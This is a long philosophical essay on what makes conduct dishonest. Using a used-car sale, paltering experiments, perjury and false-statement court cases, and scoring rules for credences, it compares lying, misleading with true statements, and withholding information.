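# Deception, Dishonesty and the Intention to Inform

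## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Dishonesty is a fault in how a person handles the truth when dealing with others. Lying is the usual example, but people also call cheating, fraud and some silences dishonest, and philosophers have not settled what these have in common. Deception, a related concept, is causing someone to believe something false. People can deceive with true words or without words, and it is far from obvious when doing so makes them dishonest.

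In an online forum discussion that began in March 2009, participants gave two short answers to that question. One participant had asked the others to judge a hypothetical case in which a man buys life insurance while hiding a plan that would have made the insurer refuse him. One participant called the purchase a con. Another objected that the company knew what was in its own contract. The company did know that, but any mistake it made was about the man. A commenter then put the defence in general terms, saying that not revealing information is different from dishonesty.

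A second commenter disagreed, and the reply contained what will go here by the name of the *wide claim*: choosing what to do so that others will form less accurate beliefs is dishonest, whether or not anything false is said. Telling people believable falsehoods is then only one way of doing it. The commenter drew the consequence for cases like the insurance buyer's. Suppose you keep a fact back because you predict that the other party would use it to foresee what you will do, and would then turn down the deal. On the wide claim you are being dishonest. (About two years later the same commenter had come to think that arguing over the word was a mere word game.)

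A third commenter answered with the old joke about the dog that has five legs if you call its tail a leg. The commenter then added a restriction, the *communication condition*, under which such conduct is dishonest only if the agent has said or otherwise communicated an intention to produce accurate beliefs. The joke implies that the wide claim depends on stretching the word "dishonest" to cover things nobody normally calls dishonest.

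The three commenters disagreed less than they seem to have thought. "Not revealing information is not dishonesty" could mean that withholding information is never dishonest, or that it is not always dishonest. The wide claim contradicts only the first reading, because the only silence it classes as dishonest is silence kept for a particular purpose. The communication condition allows that steering people towards error can be dishonest, but adds a requirement. The words "only if" make this requirement necessary, but leave open whether everyone who meets it and then misinforms people is dishonest. Taken as a complete definition, the wide claim also implies that nothing else is dishonest, which is a stronger thesis than the argument about the insurer needed.

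### Three ideas in the wide claim

The wide claim combines three ideas, about what happens to the other person, how the agent chooses, and the role of falsehood. An example will help to separate them. Ruth is selling Owen a used car. She knows that the gearbox slips once the engine is hot, but Owen doesn't.

A *belief* is the attitude of taking something to be so, and it is true or false. The gearbox is faulty, so if Owen believes that it is sound, his belief is false. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Owen might, for example, have a credence of 0.8 that the gearbox is sound. Credences can be more or less *accurate*, meaning closer to the truth or further from it, but they are not true or false. Because the gearbox is faulty, a credence of 0.8 that it is sound is less accurate than one of 0.5.

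The wide claim uses accuracy as its measure, so it covers cases in which no one acquires a false belief. Suppose Owen arrives suspicious, with a credence of 0.2 that the gearbox is sound, and Ruth's cheerful talk raises it to 0.5. He was rightly doubtful and is now undecided, so Ruth has made his credence less accurate without giving him a false belief. The forum essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* explicitly makes the same change from false belief to accuracy. It begins with the traditional idea of deception as intentionally causing a false belief and, as a first attempt at generalizing it, substitutes causing the receiver of a signal to revise its probabilities so that they become less accurate.

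For the wide claim to apply to the man, "less accurate" has to mean less accurate than what the other party would have believed if the agent had chosen differently. The insurer presumably knew nothing about the man before he applied, and his silence need not have made its estimate of him any worse than the one it started with. But the estimate was worse than the one it would have formed if he had told it everything.

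The second commenter spoke of *optimising* decisions for inaccuracy, which is narrower than causing it. Ruth parks the car in the shade because she burns easily, and the shade happens to hide some rust. Owen's beliefs about the car become less accurate, but the wide claim does not apply because Ruth did not choose the spot for its effect on his beliefs. It would apply if she had parked there to hide the rust, even though the car would be in the same place and Owen would end up with the same beliefs.

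Some people who hold a view of this general kind drop that restriction. *A Criterion for Deception*, another forum essay, counts a claim as deceptive if the speaker knows the words are creating an inaccurate picture, even if the claim is literally true. This is a weaker condition than aiming to create that picture. *On Lies and Liars* goes further and ties the word "liar" to a pattern of behaviour in which listening to the person on a given subject will predictably leave you with less accurate beliefs about the world, or about what the person thinks. Someone could fit that description without intending that result. So a person might accept the wide claim's measure of harm and still think that its requirement for the agent's state of mind is too strict or too loose.

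### Falsehood as a special case

The remaining idea, that telling falsehoods is one method among several, needs some vocabulary for the methods.

A person makes a *statement* by using conventional signs to express something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a nod in answer to a question therefore counts as a statement, but wearing a wig or faking a limp does not, assuming these are not part of a language. Ruth makes a statement if she tells Owen "the gearbox is fine", or if she nods when he asks whether it is fine. She does not make a statement if she fills the gearbox with thicker oil to quieten it before he comes.

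An *assertion* is a statement by which the speaker presents something as true and invites the hearer to rely on it. Many statements are not assertions. Suppose Ruth pats the dented bonnet and says "It's a Ferrari underneath". She has made a statement, since the encyclopedia's usage includes jokes and ironic remarks, but she has not invited Owen to rely on it.

A *lie* is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to another person. The traditional definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, also requires that the speaker intend the other person to believe the statement. Philosophers dispute this condition, and some would drop it. Ruth's statement to Owen, "The gearbox has never given me any trouble," meets the traditional definition if she believes it is false and hopes he will believe it.

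On this definition, a lie can fail to deceive anyone, and it can even be true. If Owen rolls his eyes in disbelief, Ruth has still lied to him. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta believes that his comrade Gris is staying with his cousins. To mislead his interrogators, Ibbieta tells them that Gris is hiding in the cemetery. But Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true and he deceived nobody about where Gris was.

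The forum wording of the wide claim described the special case as making literally false statements that you expect others to believe. This needs a small correction: the statements must be ones the speaker *believes* to be false, which makes the special case roughly the same as lying. Suppose the previous owner had assured Ruth that the gearbox was new, and she passed this on to Owen in good faith. Her statement would be literally false, and she would expect Owen to believe it. But she would not be choosing her words to make him less accurate, because she would think she was helping him.

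*Misleading* someone is leading them to a false belief by what one's words suggest, without saying anything one believes to be false. Suppose Owen asks whether the gearbox has given any trouble, and Ruth replies, "A garage went over it in March." The garage did, and the mechanic told her about the fault, but Owen concludes from her reply that the garage found nothing. Ruth has not lied to him, because she believes the only thing she stated, but she chose to say it because it would give him the wrong idea.

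*Deception* is the broadest of these notions. On the standard definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that is false and that the deceiver believes to be false. The lie about the gearbox, the remark about the garage and the thicker oil are all deceptions if they lead Owen to believe that the gearbox is sound. *Deception in Morality and Law*, by the legal scholars Alexander and Sherwin, defines deception as "words or conduct intended to induce false beliefs in others", which also covers the oil. This definition requires only the intention, so Ruth would be deceiving Owen even if he saw through her. The standard definition, used from here on, requires her to succeed. If she fails, she has only attempted to deceive him.

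Lying and deception therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Some lies deceive nobody because nobody believes them, and the oil deceives without being a lie. Some writers drop this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a definition of lying as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or to deprive them of true information. Under such a definition, silence can be a lie. The traditional definition rules this out because its first condition requires a statement.

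The commenter who started the exchange would thus probably have been right to say that not revealing information is not *lying*. But "dishonest" covers more than lying, so defenders of the wide claim can concede that the insurance buyer may never have told a lie without weakening their claim.

### What the communication condition adds

The wide claim concerns Ruth's purpose and Owen's beliefs. The communication condition requires Ruth to have conveyed to Owen that she meant to inform him. If she says "Ask me anything, I'll tell you straight" and then makes her remark about the garage, she meets the condition, and its supporters can agree with supporters of the wide claim that she is dishonest. If she only changes the oil before he arrives, she is still dishonest under the wide claim, but not under the communication condition, unless something else she said or did conveyed that she meant to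 give him an accurate idea of the car.

Perhaps she had communicated an intention to inform, since she advertised the car, invited Owen to look it over and stood by while he listened to the engine. That depends on how broadly one reads "or otherwise communicated", as does much of the dispute. If the phrase covers only declarations like "I'll tell you straight", the condition has the absurd result that hardly any liars are dishonest, since few of them promise candour before they lie. But if every assertion communicates an intention to inform, because it invites the hearer to rely on it, then every lie told as an assertion meets the condition. The remaining disagreement is mostly about silence, physical trickery and true remarks chosen for their false suggestions. The second reading is the charitable one, and the third commenter's sentence is consistent with it.

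Both sides have some appeal even before that is settled. In favour of the wide claim, Ruth uses the oil for the same purpose as the lie, and either way Owen drives home with a bad gearbox. If only the lie were dishonest, a person could cheat people and still be honest as long as she never lied. In favour of the condition, people constantly manage one another's beliefs without anyone feeling cheated. Someone who hides a birthday present under a pile of coats, for example, does so to keep another person believing there is no present. Read literally, the wide claim makes this dishonest, but few people would call it that unless they were defending a theory.

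### Whether it deceives, whether it is dishonest, whether it is wrong

The participant who posted the insurance case wanted to know whether the man was admirable or shameful. The replies were about whether he was dishonest, and according to the wide claim, dishonesty depends on what happens to other people's beliefs. The discussion had moved between three different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates definitional questions (what lying is, what deceiving is) from moral ones (whether either is wrong, and whether lying is worse). Dishonesty fits neither group neatly, because calling someone dishonest describes what they did and usually also blames them for it.

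An act can be dishonest without deceiving anyone. Suppose Ruth swears that the gearbox is perfect, but Owen, a mechanic, has already heard it slip and doesn't believe her. She has failed to deceive him, but she is still dishonest. (The wide claim implies this only if "so that others will form less accurate beliefs" describes her aim rather than her success.) The communication condition and the wide claim differ on whether someone can also deceive without being dishonest, and no definition of deception can settle that question.

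An act can also deceive, and be a lie by anyone's definition, without being wrong. The encyclopedia's example is lying to the Gestapo about where a Jew is hiding, which most people think is justified, though the stakes are too high to call it a white lie. *On Lies and Liars* defends a more ordinary case, lying about one's private life. It argues that the public has no claim to know whether a famous person is gay, and that people have a right to lie when they cannot otherwise fend off such prying. Readers who agree about what the person should do in these cases can still disagree about what dishonesty is. One may call the lie dishonest but justified, while another may say that a lie told to someone with no claim to the truth is not dishonest.

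An act can also be wrong without involving deception or dishonesty. Ruth tells Owen plainly that the brakes on the car she is selling will fail within the week. Owen is eighteen, has very little money and wants a car today, so he buys it, and she lets him drive away in it. Ruth has made sure that all his relevant beliefs are accurate, but she still should not have sold him the car.

This limits what examples can show. The hidden present is harmless, but that does not refute the wide claim, which says that such conduct is dishonest, not that it is bad. The evidence against the claim is that competent speakers who knew all the facts would not call the person who hid the present dishonest. Similarly, being indignant about the insurance buyer or excusing him because of his motives does not show whether he was dishonest.

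## Literal falsehood and misleading with true statements

According to the wide claim, telling believable falsehoods is one of several ways to make other people's beliefs less accurate. This could be wrong if some lies are not attempts to make anyone's beliefs less accurate. It could also be wrong if liars are dishonest because what they say is false, since someone who produces the same inaccurate beliefs with true statements is then doing something different.

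### Lies that turn out true and truths that deceive

On the traditional definition of lying, a liar wants the person addressed to believe a statement that the liar thinks is false. This excludes some statements meant to deceive eavesdroppers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two criminals think that the FBI is listening to their phone call, and one tells the other, "The pick-up is at midnight tomorrow," only to mislead the agents. He is not addressing the agents, so on this definition he has not lied to them.

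Under the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, unlike the traditional one, a lie must be false, so Sartre's prisoner Ibbieta did not lie when he happened to name his comrade's real hiding place. Experiments on such cases have produced conflicting results. Angelo and John Turri, in *The Truth About Lying* (2015), found that people mostly denied that such a speaker had lied if they could say instead that he had tried to lie and failed. Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann replied in *Lying Despite Telling the Truth* (2016) that the wording of the answers had produced this result, and found that people do call such accidentally true statements lies.

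The wide claim does not require settling that dispute. Ibbieta chose his words to make the guards search the wrong place, though they ended up with a more accurate belief. If dishonesty depends on the agent's aim, he was exactly as dishonest as he would have been if his comrade had stayed put. Making it depend on the effect would imply that a coincidence he knew nothing about made him honest, which is hard to accept.

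In the opposite case, the speaker says something they know is true. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary had a date with Valentino last night, but she answers, "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks," which is true. Mary hasn't lied, because she believes what she said, but John will probably conclude that she hasn't seen Valentino.

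The philosopher Paul Grice called this sort of suggestion an *implicature*. John asked a yes-or-no question, and he assumes that Mary is trying to answer it. Her remark about glandular fever answers it only if the illness explains why she would not have seen Valentino. So John infers that the answer is no, and Mary has relied on him to do so.

Pavel, in a joke said to have been Freud's favourite, uses a different method. He is on a train from Moscow, and when Trofim asks where he is going, he says "To Pinsk". Trofim calls him a liar, because Pavel really is going to Pinsk and said so to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk. Trofim sees through the trick, but had it worked, Pavel would have deceived him with a plain, true and complete answer. Unlike Mary's method, which needs a hearer who trusts her, Pavel's works only on someone who takes him for a liar.

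Pavel could also reverse his trick. If he wants the distrustful Trofim to know where he is really going, he can say something he believes to be false, "Minsk", to make Trofim's belief more accurate. Don Fallis calls such statements "altruistic lies", although they aren't lies on the traditional definition, since the speaker doesn't want the hearer to believe them. The servant who tells an unwelcome caller that "Madam is not at home" is in a similar position if both understand this to mean that Madam doesn't wish to see him.

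These examples do not contradict the wide claim, which covers only falsehoods that the speaker expects others to believe. If anything, that wording is slightly too narrow. A crime boss who suspects one of his men of informing to the police tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." He doesn't expect an informant to believe this, but he wants the man to think that his boss does, and so to feel safe. The boss is trying to create a false belief with a false statement, but the belief is about what he thinks, not about whether there are informants. Some philosophers have revised the traditional definition of lying to count the boss as lying. The special case needs the same revision. It should include any statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to produce a false belief, whether about the statement's subject or about what the speaker thinks.

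### Bald-faced lies

A harder objection is that some people lie without hoping to deceive anyone about anything. Thomas Carson describes a student whom a college dean has accused of cheating in an exam. The student did cheat and the dean knows it, but the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess, so the student says he didn't cheat. He does not intend the dean to believe him, and may even enjoy the thought that the dean knows. Carson's other example is a witness who denies under oath what he saw because he fears the defendant and his friends. The evidence of guilt is overwhelming, and the witness expects no one to believe him.

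Most people will want to say that both of them lie. If so, the traditional definition is wrong to require that the speaker intend the hearer to believe the statement. Carson replaces that condition with a *warrant*, an explicit or implicit guarantee that the statement is true. Roy Sorensen, who calls these statements bald-faced lies, thinks even this condition is too strict, because nobody can guarantee what everyone present knows to be false. On his view, lying is just asserting what you don't believe. One of his examples is a servant who tells an unwanted caller that the piano music she hears over the phone is only him dusting the keys.

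One way to defend the traditional definition is to say that the student and the witness do intend to deceive. Jennifer Lackey argues something close to this. She says that both are concealing information, and she counts concealing as being deceptive even if no one ends up with a false belief. That may fit the witness, who keeps his own account of events from the court, but it is hard to see what the student is concealing from a dean who already knows everything.

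Or they can deny that these are lies. One argument is that a man in fear of his life is not really asserting anything, but this doesn't apply to the student, whom nobody has threatened with violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an argument that covers both cases, based on Carson's own view of negotiation. Carson says that when two hardened negotiators each know that the other routinely misstates his limits, neither guarantees the truth of "That is the highest I can go," so neither is lying. The student also knows that the dean knows the truth, so if mutual knowledge removes the guarantee between negotiators, it should remove it for the student too.

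The parallel is good but perhaps not perfect. Neither negotiator will treat the other's figure as settled, whereas the dean has to proceed as if the student had not cheated. This difference matters on Andreas Stokke's view that to assert something is to propose that everyone in the conversation accept it for the purposes of that conversation, which they can do without believing it. The student wants the dean to accept his denial in this way, and the dean does. Critics reply that people can also agree to go along with an open pretence, and that proposing one is not asserting anything.

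Suppose that the student does lie. The dean is certain of his guilt both before and after he speaks, and the student never wanted to change that. Some lies, then, are not attempts to make anyone's beliefs less accurate. This leaves the wide claim's special case intact, since it never included falsehoods that the speaker expects no one to believe. But the student also seems dishonest, and the wide claim does not explain why. To defend it as a complete account of dishonesty, someone would have to argue that the student is brazen rather than dishonest, or that he has another audience in mind, such as someone who reads his file ten years later. Carson can stipulate that the student has no such audience in mind.

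### Whether lying is worse than misleading

Mary's case raises the other worry, that falsehood might add something of its own. Many people feel that what she did is less bad than telling John outright that she hadn't seen Valentino. A supporter of the wide claim could agree, since the claim implies only that lying and misleading are both dishonest, not that they are equally bad. But some reasons for judging Mary less harshly would, if taken far enough, show that she wasn't dishonest at all.

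Jonathan Adler examines one such reason in *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997). The liar's victim believes what he is told, but a misled hearer draws the false conclusion himself. A rational adult is responsible for the inferences he draws, so the misled hearer shares the responsibility for his mistake, and the speaker bears less of it than a liar would. When Ruth said of the car that "a garage went over it in March", Owen inferred for himself that the garage had found nothing.

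The premise about inference is weaker than it looks. Someone who believes a lie also infers that something is true because the speaker says it is. And Owen was not careless to take Ruth's reply as an answer when he had asked whether the gearbox had given any trouble. People could hardly talk to one another if they stopped treating replies as answers, and Ruth chose her remark because she knew Owen would treat it as one.

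Even if Owen shares the responsibility, it may not follow that Ruth has less. Jennifer Saul rejects this inference in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). Blame is not a fixed amount that two people must divide. A man who leaves his wallet on a café table while he goes to the counter is foolish, but that doesn't make the person who steals it less to blame.

In *Liar!* (2013), Jonathan Webber defends the common view in another way, by appealing to the speaker's credibility. People who discover that a speaker has lied to them have reason to doubt both what she states and what she suggests. If she misled them with true words, they have reason to doubt only her suggestions, and she can still be a useful source if they stick to her exact words. Lying therefore damages the credibility of her statements, which is valuable, while misleading does not. This argument depends on how people actually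 react when they discover the deception, which can be tested. It also has little to do with the person deceived, since Owen has already bought the car even if he can rely on Ruth's literal statements next time.

On the opposing side, Bernard Williams argues in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that people who take comfort in never having uttered a falsehood are making a fetish of assertion. His example is a person who says "Someone's been opening your mail" when he has been opening it himself. On this view, lying is wrong because it abuses the hearer's trust. But hearers trust speakers to say what is relevant as well as what is true, and the mail-opener abuses that trust just as thoroughly. One can reply that the two kinds of trust are not equally strong. A hearer can hold a speaker to what a sentence means, because the language fixes its meaning, but everybody knows that a speaker can later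 disown what he only suggested. This reply seems right about lawyers and politicians, but it is less convincing about a girlfriend or anyone else whose words one doesn't expect to have to parse.

Saul uses cases to argue that misleading is not in itself less bad than lying. In one, George is trying to kill Frieda, who has a dangerous peanut allergy, by cooking her a meal with peanut oil. She asks whether he has put any peanuts in the meal, and he says truthfully that he hasn't put any peanuts in. Nobody thinks better of George for having avoided a lie. If misleading were in itself less bad than lying, it should be less bad here, where everything else is the same. The obvious objection is that the difference might be real but too small to notice next to an attempted murder.

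Saul compares this with a case in which the choice of words does seem to matter. A dying woman asks her doctor how her son is. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was well, but has since learned that he was killed. Many people would admire the doctor for saying "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" instead of lying outright. Saul argues that the choice reflects well on the doctor, who is evidently trying to do right, but doesn't make the act any better. This is plausible, and it means that people who favour Mary may be judging her character. Their good opinion may also be undeserved if she chose the true sentence only so that she could defend herself later.

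### Experiments on paltering

Misleading by the active use of true statements is called *paltering*. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) opens with President Clinton telling an interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The statement was true because it was in the present tense and the relationship had ended months earlier. The paper reports two pilot studies and six experiments, nearly all about negotiation, and several bear on the arguments above.

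In a pilot study they asked 184 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School how often they misled people in various ways. About half (52%) said that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, against 21% who said the same of outright lying. The managers also said whether they thought they were being honest or dishonest when they did it. Only 5% thought that they were honest when they lied, and 32% when they paltered. So the true words made a difference to how they saw themselves, but most did not think it was enough of a difference to make them honest. (The question did describe all of it as misleading people, which may have pushed them towards that answer.)

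People will also give up a better chance of payment to avoid lying. The researchers had 550 online participants imagine that a buyer asked whether their used car, which had twice failed to start, had ever had problems. Half the participants chose between admitting the faults and lying by writing "This car has never had problems". The others chose between admitting the faults and paltering by writing that the car drives smoothly and had started the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. A successful sale paid a dollar, and the chance of a sale was 30% with honesty, 80% with the lie and 60% with the palter. Although the lie was more likely to earn the dollar, 55% of those who could lie did so, compared with 71% of those who could palter. On a seven-point scale of how ethical the message was, the palter averaged 4.05 and the lie 2.12.

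The most important test for Webber's argument was done face to face. Eighty students each played the owner of a plot of land worth far more to a commercial developer than to a builder of houses. The buyer, who was working for the researchers, intended to develop it commercially. When the student asked about this, the buyer admitted it, denied it, or paltered by saying something true but misleading, like "We have only ever developed residential property before." The lowest price students would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The palter was also almost as effective as the lie at producing the false belief. Only 8% of students who heard the palter thought that the buyer planned commercial use, compared with 3% after the lie and 92% after the truth.

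The researchers then revealed the buyer's real plans and asked the students to rate his honesty out of seven. The truthful buyer got 5.99, the palterer 2.98 and the liar 2.32. The gap between the palterer and the liar was not statistically significant, and Rogers and colleagues conclude that paltering damages a negotiator's reputation as much as lying does. With 80 students in three groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. An online version with 155 participants also found no significant difference between the palterer and the liar in how much people would trust them or how willing they were to deal with them again.

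If victims react like this, they don't keep trusting the palterer's plain statements while discounting his hints, as Webber's argument requires. But nobody asked them about the statements and the hints separately. A student who gave the palterer a low score for trust might still have believed a "yes" or "no" from him.

People who palter judge it less harshly than the people they mislead. In another version of the used-car story, 130 participants imagined having sent the misleading reply and 128 imagined having received it. On a seven-point index of honesty, trustworthiness and lack of deceptiveness, the senders rated the seller 3.42, which is still below the middle of the scale, and the receivers rated the seller 2.49. Some of this gap may come from the instructions, since only the receivers read that the seller had "knowingly" withheld the facts.

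The gap was bigger in a live online negotiation between 98 pairs. Buyers whom the researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers they had misled rated it at 2.8, though these buyers had the excuse of following instructions. Among pairs who reached a deal, buyers in the paltering group made about $1.6 million more than those told to answer honestly. But 15% of the paltering group reached no deal, compared with 2% of the other group, and the advantage disappeared once these failures were counted. Ten of the 51 buyers told to be honest paltered anyway.

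In the last experiment, 255 participants imagined paltering about the engine, either after the buyer had asked about it or after he had only remarked that he assumed it had problems. The palter and the false belief were the same in both versions. Participants rated themselves as less ethical when he had asked (2.74 against 3.41) and felt more obliged to tell him about the engine. This somewhat favors the communication condition, because someone who answers a question seems to be offering to inform the person who asked it. However, participants who volunteered the palter also rated their own ethics poorly.

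### What ordinary speakers call a lie

The third commenter's joke about the dog's tail appealed to ordinary usage, and linguists and psychologists have studied how people use the word "lie". Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who made up the story about Mary and Valentino, published the classic study, *Prototype Semantics*, in 1981. They wrote eight short stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. People then rated how far each speaker had lied. The speaker's belief affected the ratings most, followed by the intention to deceive and then by whether the statement was false. They concluded that "lie" has no strict list of conditions, and that a statement with all three features is a perfect example while others are lies to a greater or lesser degree.

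Later studies conflict on whether people count true but misleading statements as lies. In *Are False Implicatures Lies?* (2019), Benjamin Weissman and Marina Terkourafi tested many kinds of implicature and found that participants mostly did not call them lies. Statements about numbers were among the exceptions. If someone with four children says "I have two children", the sentence is true on a strict logical reading, since anyone with four has two, but people tend to consider it a lie. In *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (2021), Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer gave four hundred participants fourteen stories in which speakers deceived others by implicature. Participants did tend to call the implicatures lies, especially if they thought the speaker had committed himself to what he suggested.

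Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the stories and answer options, as it did with accidental truths. Either way, these studies are about the word "lie", and "dishonest" covers more than lying. The joke would count against the wide claim only if people were equally reluctant to use the word "dishonest", but what the managers at Harvard said about their own palters suggests they are not.

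### Two court cases

A person's liberty sometimes depends on whether a court treats a misleading truth as a falsehood. In Bronston v. United States (1973), the American Supreme Court considered an answer very like Mary's. A creditor's lawyer had questioned Samuel Bronston, a film producer, under oath during his company's bankruptcy proceedings. Bronston said that he had no Swiss bank accounts, which was true. The lawyer asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury.

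The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The perjury statute applied to a witness who states what he does not believe to be true, and Bronston believed everything he said. The Court accepted that in casual conversation a listener might well take his answer to mean that he had never had a personal account. But a lawyer examining a witness is supposed to notice when the answer doesn't fit the question, and to ask again.

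This is Adler's argument about shared responsibility, and it is a good one in a courtroom. The lawyer has training, time, and the power to make the witness answer, and he knows the witness may be hostile. Owen, listening to an engine in Ruth's driveway, may be suspicious but has none of the lawyer's other advantages. So the ruling gives little support to the view that misleading is generally less bad than lying, and the court did not find that Bronston had been honest.

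Thompson v. United States, which the Supreme Court decided in March 2025, concerned statements that Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, made about a debt. He had borrowed $110,000 from a bank and later another $20,000 and $89,000, for a total of $219,000. The bank failed, and in February 2018 a company collecting for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, sent him a bill for $269,120.58, including interest. He called to ask where that number had come from and said that he had borrowed $110,000. A week later he mentioned the same figure to two FDIC contractors. A jury found him guilty on two counts under Section 1014, a federal law that makes it a crime to knowingly make "any false statement" to influence the FDIC. He served four months in prison, according to Howe, in *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on “false statement” charges*.

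Thompson argued that he *had* borrowed $110,000. The lower courts held that this was no defence, because in their part of the country a misleading statement could count as a false one. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The law-school case note *Thompson v. United States* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. A misleading statement can be true, so "misleading" does not mean the same as "false". Congress also covered both when it wanted to, by prohibiting "a false or misleading statement" in other sections of the same criminal code. The words "or misleading" would be redundant in those sections if "false" already included "misleading".

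That argument counts against citing the case to show that true statements can't be dishonest, because misleading people with the truth is a crime where Congress added the extra words. The case note also defends the narrow reading by appeal to the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, but no such rule applies when deciding whether to call somebody dishonest.

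The Court sent the question of whether Thompson's statements were true back to the lower courts, as Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability* points out. Justice Jackson, who agreed with the ruling, thought they had little left to do because the jury had already found the statements false. Justice Alito stressed that a statement's truth has to be judged in context. Context matters a great deal when a statement gives a number. "I borrowed $110,000" is true of a man who borrowed $219,000 in the same way that "I have two children" is true of a mother of four. But Thompson was disputing the size of a bill, and in that setting a listener would naturally take the figure as the whole amount.

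The Court had faced the same problem in Bronston. The trial judge there imagined someone who enters a shop fifty times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. In a footnote, the justices doubted that this answer was even technically true. On that approach, a reply that gives too small a number can be false because of the question it answers, which makes Thompson's defence much weaker than Bronston's.

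## What makes a belief less accurate

In both court cases, someone could have come to believe something false, such as that Thompson had borrowed only $110,000. But misinforming people often just makes them less sure of something true, or keeps them from learning it. The wide claim covers these cases too, because it is about accuracy.

### Eight ways of deceiving

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), counted eight ways of deceiving someone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, there are four things that can happen to the other person's beliefs, and the deceiver can either cause each of them or allow it. In the case of Ruth, who is selling Owen a car with a faulty gearbox, they might look like this:

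| What happens to Owen | Ruth causes it | Ruth allows it |
|---|---|---|
| He gains a false belief | She tells him the gearbox is sound | She hears a neighbour tell him it is sound and doesn't correct the neighbour |
| He keeps a false belief | She talks him out of having a garage check it | He arrives thinking it is sound and she says nothing |
| He loses a true belief | She argues with his suspicions until he has no view | He forgets a warning he once read and she doesn't remind him |
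| He never gains a true belief | She hides the garage's report | She leaves the report in a drawer and doesn't mention it |

Many philosophers accept only the first two entries in the middle column as deception. One reason, according to the encyclopedia, is that ignorance is different from error. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is has made no mistake, unlike someone who thinks it is Riga. So a person who hides a page of the newspaper to stop someone reading about a distant earthquake keeps her ignorant of it, but arguably doesn't deceive her.

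This boundary matters much less to the wide claim, because credences put ignorance and error on one scale. Suppose the gearbox is faulty. Owen loses a true belief if his credence that it is sound rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and gains a false one if it rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but both changes move him 0.4 further from the truth.

Credences also help with what Roy Sorensen calls knowledge-lies, which are meant to keep someone from knowing the truth without making him believe the lie. In the film *Spartacus*, the Romans want to know which of their captives is Spartacus, and one man after another claims to be him. *Knowledge-lies re-examined* (2018) argues that such lies are not intended to deceive, because they are not meant to make the hearer more confident in a falsehood. But suppose the Romans had a credence of 0.9 in the right man before anyone spoke. Any probability that man loses must go to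 the other captives, so the Romans become more confident in some falsehoods, even if no single one becomes likely.

The move to accuracy covers too much in one respect. If you drug a man to make him believe in vampires, you have chosen what to do so that his beliefs will be less accurate. Several philosophers the encyclopedia cites would not call this deception, because they think a deceiver has to work through evidence, for example by writing a book that claims to prove there are vampires in England. "Dishonest" also seems the wrong word for drugging someone. Supporters of the wide claim can accept the same limit and apply their claim only to people who affect others' beliefs by supplying or withholding evidence.

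### Two ways to score a credence

Comparing the accuracy of credences requires a *scoring rule*. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a credence and the statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. So a credence of *c* scores (1 − *c*)² if the statement is true and *c*² if it is false. The score measures inaccuracy, so lower is better. Ruth's gearbox is not sound, so if Owen has a credence of 0.8 that it is, his score is 0.8² = 0.64. At a credence of 0.5, it would be 0.25.

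The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the person gave the truth. Owen gave the truth a probability of 0.2, so he scores −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At 0.5, he would score about 0.69. The two rules differ most at the extremes, where someone who is certain of a falsehood has a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic score.

When there are only two possibilities, the rules always rank any two credences the same way for accuracy. With more than two, the rankings can differ. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* uses the logarithmic score, and one of its readers described a case in which the rankings do differ. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, east, south or west. Two thirds of the witnesses she might meet are helpful, and the rest want to send her the opposite way. She knows all this. The object is in the north, and an unhelpful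 witness tells her "south". Her probability for the south rises from 1/4 to 2/3. Her probability for the north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, because anyone who says "south" is either helpfully giving the true location or hiding that the object is in the north.

By the logarithmic score she has become more accurate (1.10, down from 1.39), because this score depends only on the probability she gives to the truth. When there are several possibilities, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all of them, and by that measure she has become less accurate (0.89, up from 0.75). She then walks south, which is the worst thing she could do. If accuracy matters because it helps people to act, the Brier score is the better measure here. That doesn't prove it is better in general, and philosophers still disagree about which rule to use, though the rules give the same result in most everyday cases.

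### Accurate by whose lights

Ruth would not have been dishonest if she had passed on the previous owner's false assurance in good faith. Under the wide claim, we therefore have to judge people's actions by what they themselves believe is true, and the philosopher Sam Fox Krauss has worked out how to do this with credences.

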